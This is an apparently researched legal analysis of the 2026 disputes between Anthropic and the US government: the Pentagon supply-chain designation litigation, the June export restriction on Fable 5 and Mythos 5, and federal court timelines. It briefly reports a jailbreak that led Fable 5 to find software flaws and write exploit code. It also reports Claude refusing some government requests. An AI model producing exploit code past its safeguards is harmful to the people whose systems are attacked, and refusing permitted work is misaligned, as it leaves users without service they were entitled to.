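The D.C. Circuit agreed to expedite the case and heard argument only 41 days after refusing the stay. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth's judgment at all, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The decision then took another 129 days, partly because the judges asked for more written argument. The D.C. Circuit's docket shows that they requested additional briefs two days after the hearing. On June 3 Hegseth rejected Anthropic's request to reconsider the exclusion. Later that month the court combined Anthropic's second petition with its first and scheduled another round of briefs, which lasted until August 3. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third member of the panel, would have refused that round.

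The Pentagon's 180 days for removing Claude ran out at the start of September, more than three weeks before the September 25 ruling. The Pentagon was supposed to have finished replacing Claude by then, so even if Anthropic had won, it might have had to persuade the Pentagon to buy Claude again.

### Two readings of "supply chain risk"

In August, Judge Lin had ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the ban and the section 3252 designation violated the First Amendment, due process and the APA. She rejected only the claims against some of the agencies and the argument that the president had no power to give such an order. Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion 2–1. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it, and Henderson dissented.

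The wording of the two statutes explains part of the difference. Section 3252 requires "an adversary" seeking to sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, and Judge Lin held that a supplier who argues openly about contract terms is not one. She reasoned that the statute would not restrict the Secretary at all if a company could become an adversary by being stubborn or asking too many questions. The D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with her reading of section 3252, but section 4713 covers "any person" and ends its list with "otherwise manipulate". Most of the Washington case depended on those last two words.

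The majority read "manipulate" neutrally, to cover any company that designs a product to refuse some functions, whatever its reasons. It accepted that Anthropic means well, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority thought Anthropic met the definition because it trains Claude to follow a written set of principles and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons.

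Because the word follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", Henderson took it to mean deliberate, deceptive acts of the same kind. She concluded that Congress had not aimed the law at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. (Krumins and Ligon mistakenly write in their summary of the case that she found Anthropic did fit the definition.) Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also thinks the majority read the law too broadly. He criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements pointed to a narrower set of threats.

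The text gives some support to both readings. Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, and in 2018 it wrote "manipulate" where the older statute has "subvert", which suggests it wanted a broader law. But every AI developer manipulates its models in the majority's sense, because training encourages some behavior and discourages the rest. If the majority is right, the definition covers almost every AI company, and the only real limits are the Secretary's findings that an exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would work.

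The two courts also treated those findings differently, although both statutes require them. Judge Lin found only boilerplate in the record, with no discussion of any milder measure, and held that Hegseth had not made the reasoned determination the law requires. The D.C. Circuit majority found it sufficient that he had chosen "a clean break" over a slow and uncertain review of how each contractor used Claude. The difference comes from how much explanation each court expected from the Secretary, not from the statutory definitions.

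The two courts also disagreed about the technology. Anthropic's witnesses told Judge Lin that the company can't see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems. A deployed model doesn't change by itself, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new version before approving it. The government did not dispute any of this. The D.C. Circuit majority replied that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever, which it called "AI systems that remain trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version.

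The majority also pointed out that Claude's restrictions had already blocked government work, as when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Judge Lin thought this proved little, because the agency was using the commercial version rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. Testing should catch most such refusals, but nobody can test every situation that might come up in a war. That is a real worry about any company's model, and by the summer the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors.

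### Opposite findings on retaliation

The courts disagree more sharply over free speech, because that disagreement doesn't depend on which statute applied. Judge Lin saw the government's action as retaliation for criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw it as a response to the refusal of a contract term.

The majority and Judge Lin considered somewhat different speech. The majority considered Anthropic's support for stricter AI regulation, which it agreed the First Amendment protects, and found no link between that support and the exclusion. This finding is easy to accept, because Anthropic had campaigned for regulation for years while the Pentagon kept buying Claude. Judge Lin considered Anthropic's public statements about the contract dispute itself, for which the evidence of a link is much stronger. In his memorandum, Michael gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through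 the press" as one reason the risk had grown, and Hegseth accused it in his post of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

The timing doesn't show whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's refusal or its criticism, because Amodei's statement of February 26, one day before the ban, both refused the Pentagon's term and criticized it. The ultimatum two days before the statement favors the majority's account, since Hegseth had said then what he would do if Anthropic refused the term and that it could avoid this by accepting. Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the history of the relationship. The Pentagon had worked under the same two limits for two years, praised the product and never recorded a supply chain concern until after the dispute had reached the newspapers.

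Michael's memorandum gives both reasons. He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and rose again when it took the dispute to the press. The government therefore had to prove that it would have acted the same way without the speech, and its lawyers argued that a silent refusal would have created the same risk. Judge Lin was not persuaded, partly because the Pentagon had kept negotiating, apparently amicably, while its leaders prepared to punish the company publicly.

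The scope of each measure also mattered. Courts give the government more freedom when it acts as a buyer, but Judge Lin held that a ban covering every agency, and every contractor's unrelated business, went far beyond buying. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower measure that kept Claude out of the Pentagon's own supply chain, which looks much more like a buyer's decision. A judge could consistently see it that way and still consider the wider ban a reprisal.

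Retaliation would be harder to prove in a future dispute if officials imposed the same ban in neutral language. Earlier in 2026, the Ninth Circuit had rejected a federal workers' union's retaliation claim because the executive order itself contained no hostile remarks, although the talking points accompanying it did. Judge Lin distinguished that case because Trump and Hegseth had put their hostility into the orders themselves.

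### The government's best argument

The government's position is strongest if we set the posts aside and consider what a military needs from a supplier. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he argues that it can't reasonably expect to become part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations." Voters can remove the officials who decide how to fight a war but not the board of a technology company.

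The limits also raised a practical problem. Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander might reasonably refuse to depend on a phone call to the company in the middle of an operation. The dispute over the operation abroad left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would be available when needed. Contract limits also need interpretation, and in an urgent situation the two sides may disagree about what counts as surveillance or as an autonomous weapon.

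The Pentagon could simply have stopped buying Claude, as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it do. The government's best argument for using a designation rather than an ordinary cancellation is that Claude would still have been present in other contractors' products, where the Pentagon has no direct contract with Anthropic to end. Judge Lin gave this argument little credit because Michael's memorandum had not mentioned it and because ordinary procurement rules already include ways to deal with risky subcontractors.

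The argument justifies only part of what the government did in February. It supports refusing Anthropic's terms, canceling its contract and probably keeping Claude out of weapons that other companies build. It does not justify making the housing finance regulator stop using Claude, or barring an airline that flies troops from using it for customer service. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

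### Where the two limits still apply

Anthropic never accepted the "all lawful uses" term, so its own contracts still contain both safety commitments. They apply to ordinary customers as part of a stricter general policy, and to national security customers who use Claude through partner companies under the looser government version. The limits should also have covered any Pentagon use of Claude during the phase-out, although Anthropic has no way to check.

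Anthropic's limits no longer do much to restrict the military, the customer for which they mattered most. Hegseth's January policy requires every AI supplier to accept any lawful use, and OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. The Pentagon can therefore seek from another company what Anthropic refused to supply. Neither court could have prevented that, because Anthropic had no right to make the Pentagon accept its terms. The injunction protected Anthropic from losing its other customers while it kept its limits, which may have allowed it to afford to hold out.

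Other suppliers now have to consider what happened to Anthropic. Henderson warned that whichever company replaces it will also have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a threat to national security. A company with more government business, or less money, may well agree rather than spend six months in litigation over two restrictions.

### The request for a rehearing

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. Its main argument, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, is that the panel's decision leaves American companies open to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand. Leon Panetta, who has run both the Pentagon and the CIA, supported the request, as did other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l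 Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would rehear the case because it had already reversed three rulings for the executive.

The full court made two well-known reversals of this kind in 2020. It took about five months to overturn a panel decision that blocked the House of Representatives from suing to enforce a subpoena against Don McGahn, a former White House counsel. Another panel had ordered a trial judge to drop the prosecution of Michael Flynn, Trump's first national security adviser, and the full court overturned that decision after about ten weeks. Henderson had voted for the executive's side on both panels, which makes it harder to dismiss her dissent in Anthropic's case as distrust of presidents.

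Three reversals are weak evidence about the odds, because we don't know how many similar rulings the full court left alone. But they do show that the court will take such a case when enough of its judges think a panel was badly wrong, and a divided decision that could apply to nearly every AI supplier is a plausible candidate.

A rehearing would not by itself help Anthropic sell to the Pentagon. Agreeing to rehear the case would normally set aside the panel's judgment, but the exclusion would stay in force unless the court also suspended it, which it refused to do in April. WIRED expects the two cases to continue for years, Bot Mutiny reports, but contractors have to decide sooner what to do. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

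## The June 2026 model restrictions and pressure without a formal order

On June 12, 2026, while the D.C. Circuit was still considering Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, the Commerce Department required the company to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off for all users that evening. The government lifted the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it. Also in June, OpenAI held back a new model because officials had asked it to.

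### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend computer systems. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government reviews of advanced models. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, notes that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing.

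The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way to get past a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had separately announced that it jailbroke Fable 5 within a few hours, but it is unclear whether this influenced the decision.

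The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote that the White House asked Dario Amodei to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic, who said the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and that nobody had told it of a national security threat before then. Amodei spoke to senior officials several times before the order and argued that the jailbreak was narrow. So he probably knew about the complaint, but may not have known how seriously officials took it.

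The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. It required the company to get a license to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

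Anthropic later tried the technique on older and weaker models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing center examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

After two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. It let a list of "trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. The government's stated worry was that the models would reach hostile users, and it knew who used Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5 was open to the general public. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

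Anthropic made several concessions in the meantime. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to its models, staff to help with testing, and computing power. The full terms may go further. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", and notes that he didn't elaborate.

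None of the published promises affects Anthropic's limits on military use or surveillance. In June the government wanted tighter safeguards, whereas in February the Pentagon had wanted looser ones. But Anthropic had to negotiate while its best product was off the market, and officials who wanted it to drop a safety commitment could put it in the same position.

### A new use of export law

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions Lutnick's letter relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the export-control statute authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets officials tell a company that it needs a license because an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

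Officials can do this with immediate effect by sending a private letter, known as an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had often sent these letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

The main legal doubt is whether a person who uses a model over the internet receives an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that such a user sends questions and gets answers, but never gets the model's source code or its weights, the numbers set during training. Commerce itself had advised exporters in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, a step that would have been unnecessary if the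 law already covered it.

The government could respond that access may give away part of the technology, because a foreign competitor can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the replies. Rozenshtein (2026) suggests another argument in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and an answer that helps someone carry out a cyberattack might qualify. He considers the legal framework at least plausible, unlike the one behind the Pentagon's designations. But his argument most naturally supports blocking only dangerous answers. To justify blocking all answers, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the fact in dispute.

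The restriction also fit its purpose poorly. Mayer Brown accepts that officials had grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for restricting every foreigner in the world on that basis. The rule covered a Canadian programmer as well as a Chinese spy, but not an American criminal, because export law doesn't restrict Americans' access within the country. Commerce seems to have accepted the poor fit because export law was quick to use.

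On June 18, some members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department asking whether it had gone through the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 requires before it identifies an emerging technology. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) also asks what authority the department would rely on if it hadn't.

### The customer that sued

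Anthropic did not challenge the June restriction in court. It publicly disagreed with the order, but it called the dispute "a misunderstanding" and wrote that it was working to restore access as soon as possible. After a customer sued, an Anthropic spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was "grateful to the administration" for trying to resolve the matter quickly. Anthropic did not directly explain why it didn't sue, but these statements suggest that it expected negotiation to be faster.

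The customer was Legion LegalTech, a San Jose startup that makes software for lawyers. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. Some of Legion's software developers are Canadians working in Canada, so it would have stayed partly cut off even if Anthropic had found a way to readmit Americans. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes Legion as calling the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". According to Stanciuc's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company asked the judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would also seek an injunction.

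Legion argued mainly that no statute authorized the restriction. It had a contractual right to use Fable 5, and it argued that the export-control statute didn't let Commerce take that right away. It said the same of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most US sanctions, because that law protects trade in "informational materials". Commerce hadn't cited the 1977 law, so Legion was presumably trying to rule it out as a fallback. Legion also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance.

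No judge ruled on any of this. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and Legion had dropped the case by the end of July. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, as saying that the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning".

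A case usually becomes moot, meaning that the court has nothing left to order, once the government withdraws the measure. Courts make an exception for measures that end too quickly for anyone to litigate them fully, if the same plaintiff is likely to face one again. Legion might have been able to continue under that exception, but it would have been paying lawyers to litigate over access it had already regained.

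A prompt suit is unlikely to have ended the June restriction sooner, even though the restriction lasted 18 days and Anthropic's March suit took only 17 to win an injunction. If Anthropic had sued on the evening of June 12 and the judge had moved at the March pace, the ruling would have come on June 29, one day before the controls ended. With the same seven-day delay as in March, the injunction would not have taken effect until July 6. If Anthropic had again spent ten days preparing its case, the ruling would have come on July 9, more than a week after Fable 5 was back.

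A temporary restraining order could have come sooner, but a judge would have had to suspend a national security measure within days, on a question no court had considered. Anthropic also could not have brought the legal claims that companies most often use against agencies, because Congress has exempted export controls from them.

### The export-control exemption

The exemption is in section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code. With narrow exceptions, it provides that export-control functions "shall not be subject to" several sections of the Administrative Procedure Act. These include sections 701 to 706, which let people challenge agency decisions in court and contain the arbitrary-and-capricious test. They also include the sections that require agencies to take public comment on new rules and to hold certain formal hearings.

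Under the APA, an order that gives no explanation is easy to challenge, as the Pentagon's case before Judge Lin showed. But a company that receives an equally unexplained letter from Commerce can't win on that ground. It has to show that the department violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its statutory authority.

Congress made a similar choice in the Export Administration Act of 1979, which, according to a history by the National Academies, was the only major export-control statute at the time that exempted the Commerce Department from APA review. One reason for such an exemption is that export decisions often depend on intelligence and diplomacy, which judges are badly placed to assess. Another is that an exporter who got an order suspended might ship the goods before the case ended. The second reason also applies to AI models, since nobody can take back what a hostile user has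 learned from one.

The exemption leaves companies few grounds to challenge export rules in court, as FedEx's case shows. FedEx sued in 2019 because the government could punish it under those rules for carrying a forbidden item inside a package, even though it handles millions of packages and can't inspect them all. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), it argued before the U.S. District Court for D.C. that the rules violated due process and exceeded the statute. The district court dismissed the case, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal in 2022, three years after FedEx sued. The appeals court held that, without the APA, a plaintiff must show that an agency plainly violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory".

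Legion had a good argument that remote access is not an export, but its case might well have failed under the FedEx standard. Under the APA, a judge would have decided which reading of the statute was best. Commerce could win under FedEx with a weaker reading, as long as the statute didn't clearly rule it out.

The First Amendment offers another way around the exemption. In the 1990s the EFF, a digital rights group, helped establish that computer code can be protected speech. It represented the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who sued in 1995 to challenge export controls that restricted him from publishing an encryption program. A district judge ruled in 1996 that code is speech, and an appeals panel agreed in 1999. The full appeals court then decided to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein's case ended much as Legion's did, but after years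 rather than weeks. It also concerned the publication of code, and paid access to a model on a company's own servers is less certain to get the same protection.

### Requests and unpublished rules

On June 26, the day Commerce partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for only a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited launch, which the company called a "short-term step" toward wider availability. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes the partners as government-approved.

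The arrangement continued after June. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relays a mid-July CNBC report that the government was choosing which organizations could use the most capable models from both companies. The White House maintained that participation was voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed. *License to Model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) questions how voluntary any review can be after Commerce's treatment of Anthropic.

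OpenAI may have had its own reasons to agree. A developer unsure how people will misuse a new model may prefer to start with a few trusted users and be glad to share responsibility with the government. But OpenAI would also have known from the June restriction on Anthropic what could happen if it refused. Either motive would lead to the same limited launch, so an outsider can't easily tell which one mattered.

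A court would have trouble reviewing such a request even without the export exemption. A company that turns down a request has broken no rule, so a judge may find no final action to review. If an OpenAI customer sued over the limited launch, the government could answer that OpenAI made the decision. And if the request came by phone, the company that received it may be the only witness and may not want to testify.

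The administration has announced that its framework for reviewing models before release was complete by August 1, but has described it only in general terms. On August 7 the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the full text in a *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). It also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

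Protect Democracy sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices on September 1. The same day, it filed its *Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which asked the court to make them process its requests faster. Allen's page on the case, last updated on September 2, lists no ruling.

The export exemption doesn't prevent this suit, because its list of excluded APA sections omits section 552, which contains the Freedom of Information Act. Commerce can still withhold some records, such as information from license applications. A victory would produce documents, but it wouldn't suspend the framework or let anyone use a model sooner. A later plaintiff would probably need those documents, though, to prove that the voluntary rules have consequences for companies that ignore them.

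### When a request becomes coercion

The Supreme Court first dealt with this kind of pressure in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had set up a commission to protect young people from obscene books. The commission couldn't ban anything, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer would then visit to ask how they had responded. One large distributor stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued. The state argued that the commission only gave advice. The Court held that this was still censorship, because people don't lightly ignore an official's veiled threat.

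*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) applied that principle to a regulator. After the February 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, Maria Vullo, New York's chief insurance regulator, allegedly told executives at Lloyd's of London that she would overlook unrelated violations if they stopped insuring gun groups such as the NRA. She also published letters urging insurers and banks to reconsider their ties to these groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the NRA had a valid claim if it could prove these allegations. An official who pressured an AI company's cloud provider or customers because of the company's public statements would be doing something similar.

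A plaintiff has to show that a reasonable person would have understood the official's words as a threat of government action, and that the purpose was to punish or suppress speech. Judges consider the official's tone and power over the listener, whether the listener took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Officials may criticize a company, try to persuade it, and enforce the law against it for genuine reasons.

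The NRA sued in May 2018 and waited six years for a ruling that its complaint described a First Amendment violation, which it still had to prove. The case went back to the appeals court, which ruled in July 2025 that Vullo had qualified immunity, a doctrine that protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. After seven years, the law was clearer for future plaintiffs, but the NRA had lost its damages claim against her.

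*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) made it harder for third parties to sue. Two states and five social media users claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. They sued in May 2022 and won a preliminary injunction 14 months later, after collecting thousands of pages of emails and testimony. The Supreme Court suspended the injunction and then reversed it, because the plaintiffs hadn't shown that the officials they sued were likely to harm them again. Platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, and had begun doing so before much of the pressure. To get an injunction, each plaintiff needed evidence that a particular official's pressure would probably lead a platform to restrict that plaintiff's posts in the near future.

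An AI company that receives a threat directly is in a stronger position than the users in *Murthy*, because it knows what the official told it and why it gave in. A customer like Legion is in a weaker position, though it could at least point to a formal letter that forced Anthropic to act. A customer shut out by OpenAI's limited launch would have to prove that OpenAI would have acted differently if nobody had asked.

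This kind of proof takes time because the evidence is in private calls and messages. A plaintiff normally has to survive a motion to dismiss before it can demand them, and officials may then claim that their internal discussions are privileged. The company can speed up the process by publishing what it heard, as Anthropic did in February, but that risks provoking the official further.

These cases also protect speech, not contract terms. If an official quietly asks a company to remove a limit on surveillance from its next contract and hints that a competitor would agree, the company may feel threatened, but a judge may see ordinary bargaining by a customer. The claim is stronger if the official mentions the company's public criticism or threatens to use an unrelated power, such as export licensing.

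The evidence that the June restriction was retaliation is mixed. Hegseth celebrated it, and Rozenshtein noted at the time that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But Hegseth runs a different department from the one that issued the order, and within two weeks the government had also asked OpenAI to limit a launch. That makes it more believable that a general worry about cyberattacks motivated the restriction, though OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, received only a request.

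### The case for acting before a hearing

The government's best argument in June was that it couldn't safely wait. Sacks said that the jailbreak gave users a working cyberweapon and that the export order was a last resort after Anthropic had refused to act. If he was right, each day of legal argument would have given attackers another day to find flaws in banks or power grids. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the reasoning that officials should stop the possible export first and settle the technical questions afterward.

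Anthropic's later tests suggest that the danger was small, but officials had to decide before they could know that. They had a warning from a credible company that was also an investor in Anthropic. They also knew that Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, could find and exploit software flaws better than almost any human expert. A mistaken shutdown costs money and disrupts customers, but wrongly waiting could lead to irreversible damage. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. In its June 12 statement, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

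In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago's inspectors seize and destroy poultry they judged spoiled without a hearing, because the owner could sue for damages afterward if the meat had been good. In 1981 it upheld a law that lets federal inspectors close a dangerous surface mine at once. Under that law, the owner could ask for temporary relief and get a decision within five days.

The June order had neither safeguard. Lutnick imposed it "until further notice", and his own department decided when to end it. If the order was a mistake, sovereign immunity left Anthropic and Legion little prospect of recovering their losses from the 18 days.

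## How long federal courts take

Anthropic won its injunction 17 days after it sued, which was quick even for an urgent case. Suits by other companies that fought national-security restrictions are a better comparison than the federal judiciary's detailed figures on how long lawsuits last, because those figures cover every kind of suit and most suits are not urgent. There are few such companies and most are Chinese, but court records give the dates of each step in their cases.

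### The official figures

In the year to June 30, 2026, the median civil case in a federal district court ended 6.9 months after filing, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. The few cases that went to trial took a median of 33.7 months to get there. The two districts that matter most here, Washington, D.C., and Northern California, close cases at about the national pace, but cases in Washington take much longer to reach trial. The California figures are from U.S. Courts' *Comparison of Districts Within the First Circuit*, which also covers the other circuits.

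| Median months, year to June 30, 2026 | Filing to end of case | Filing to trial |
|---|---|---|
| All district courts | 6.9 | 33.7 |
| District of Columbia | 7.1 | 66.4 |
| Northern District of California | 7.0 | 29.9 |

An appeal adds most of a year. U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary* gives a median of 10.9 months from the notice of appeal to the end of the case in the D.C. Circuit, and 11.5 months in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. For ordinary civil cases that appeals judges decided on the merits in the year to September 30, 2025, U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A* gives a median of 27.5 months from the first filing in the lower court to the last appellate opinion in the D.C. Circuit, and 32.3 months in the Ninth.

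These medians are a poor guide for a company under pressure, mainly because they measure the time to the end of the case. If a judge grants an injunction after three weeks and enters final judgment after three years, the case is counted as taking three years, even though the injunction may have saved the company.

Most federal civil cases are also very different from a dispute with the Pentagon. U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* counts 355,243 civil cases that ended in the year to September 30, 2025. About 15 percent ended without any court action, and only 0.4 percent reached trial. The trial figures are even less relevant here, because judges decide most challenges to federal agencies on the administrative record, without a trial. In Washington, D.C., so few civil cases go to trial that the judiciary gave no median time to trial for 2021 or 2025.

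Courts also take urgent cases ahead of others. 28 U.S.C. § 1657 requires federal courts to expedite suits that seek a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction, and judges can shorten the deadlines in other cases for good reason.

Judges have more control over the lawyers' deadlines than over how long they take to write their decisions. U.S. Courts' *Table B-4* shows how long each stage of an appeal takes. In the D.C. Circuit, the median time from the notice of appeal to the last main brief was 7.4 months. Judges there typically took 5.4 months after oral argument to issue a decision, compared with only 1.4 months in the Ninth Circuit. In Anthropic's case in Washington, the court hurried the lawyers, but the ruling still came 200 days after the petition.

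### Challenges to executive action since 2025

The websites Just Security and Lawfare keep running lists of lawsuits against the second Trump administration, with filing dates and the latest developments. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse at the University of Michigan adds written summaries and, for many cases, the docket. Its copy of the D.C. Circuit's docket shows, for example, that Anthropic filed its emergency motion on March 11, two days after its petition, and that the court denied the motion 28 days later.

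Each of the three collections contains cases chosen because they matter to the public, so none is a random sample. The collections also include many suits by states, unions and immigrants, which may move at a different pace from a company's. They mainly record who sued and who won, so a reader has to work out from the dates how long the courts took.

The table shows how long federal courts took in four well-known suits from 2025, counted in days from filing. The appeals court column shows when judges refused to suspend the lower court's order.

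| Subject of the suit | First order against the government | Appeals court ruling | Supreme Court emergency ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deportations under the Alien Enemies Act (*J.G.G. v. Trump*) | Same day | 11 | 23 |
| Canceled teacher-training grants (*California v. Department of Education*) | 4 | 15 | 29 |
| Mass layoffs of federal workers (*AFGE v. Trump*) | 11 | 32 | 71 |
| Birthright citizenship (*CASA v. Trump*) | 15 | 38 | 157 |

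These four cases give an idea of how fast federal courts can act. A district judge can act within hours if people are about to board a deportation flight. The Supreme Court took nine or ten days to rule on the first two government requests, 36 days on the layoffs, and 106 days on birthright citizenship, where it heard oral argument first. The cases can't give a reliable average because they were hand-picked, and all of them reached the Supreme Court because the government lost in a lower court and thought the case important enough to ask for help.

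By these standards, Anthropic's 17 days in California were ordinary. In three of the four suits, the first relief was a temporary restraining order, whereas Anthropic's was a preliminary injunction, which usually takes longer. Early relief may also be brief. The Supreme Court lifted or narrowed all four orders in the table, the first of them after 23 days.

### A case that hurried to the end

The tariff litigation that ended in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) is a good measure of how fast a major case can reach a final ruling. On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the sanctions law that Legion later tried to rule out in its suit over Fable 5. V.O.S. Selections, a New York wine importer, and four other small businesses sued in the Court of International Trade, a federal court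 that specializes in customs disputes. Learning Resources, an Illinois maker of educational toys, sued separately in Washington.

| Date | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| April 14, 2025 | V.O.S. Selections sues | 12 |
| May 28 | The trade court rules against the tariffs | 56 |
| May 29 | An appeals court suspends that ruling | 57 |
| August 29 | The appeals court also rules against the tariffs | 149 |
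| September 9 | The Supreme Court agrees to hear the case | 160 |
| November 5 | The Supreme Court hears argument | 217 |
| February 20, 2026 | The Supreme Court rules against the tariffs | 324 |

The courts saved time at almost every stage. The trade court could skip the preliminary injunction and go straight to a final judgment because the dispute was mostly about the meaning of a statute. All the participating active judges heard the appeal together, which ruled out a request to rehear a three-judge decision. The Supreme Court then agreed to hear the case within 11 days. The case took 137 days from the first filing to the appeals ruling, compared with more than two years for an ordinary civil case.

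Relief was still slow for the importers, who paid the tariffs throughout the litigation because the appeals court suspended the trade court's ruling after one day. Learning Resources won a separate injunction 37 days after it sued, but the judge suspended that too while the government appealed. The Supreme Court eventually ordered the company's suit dismissed because only the trade court had the power to hear it. Learning Resources' win in Washington would have gained it nothing if V.O.S. Selections hadn't also sued in the trade court.

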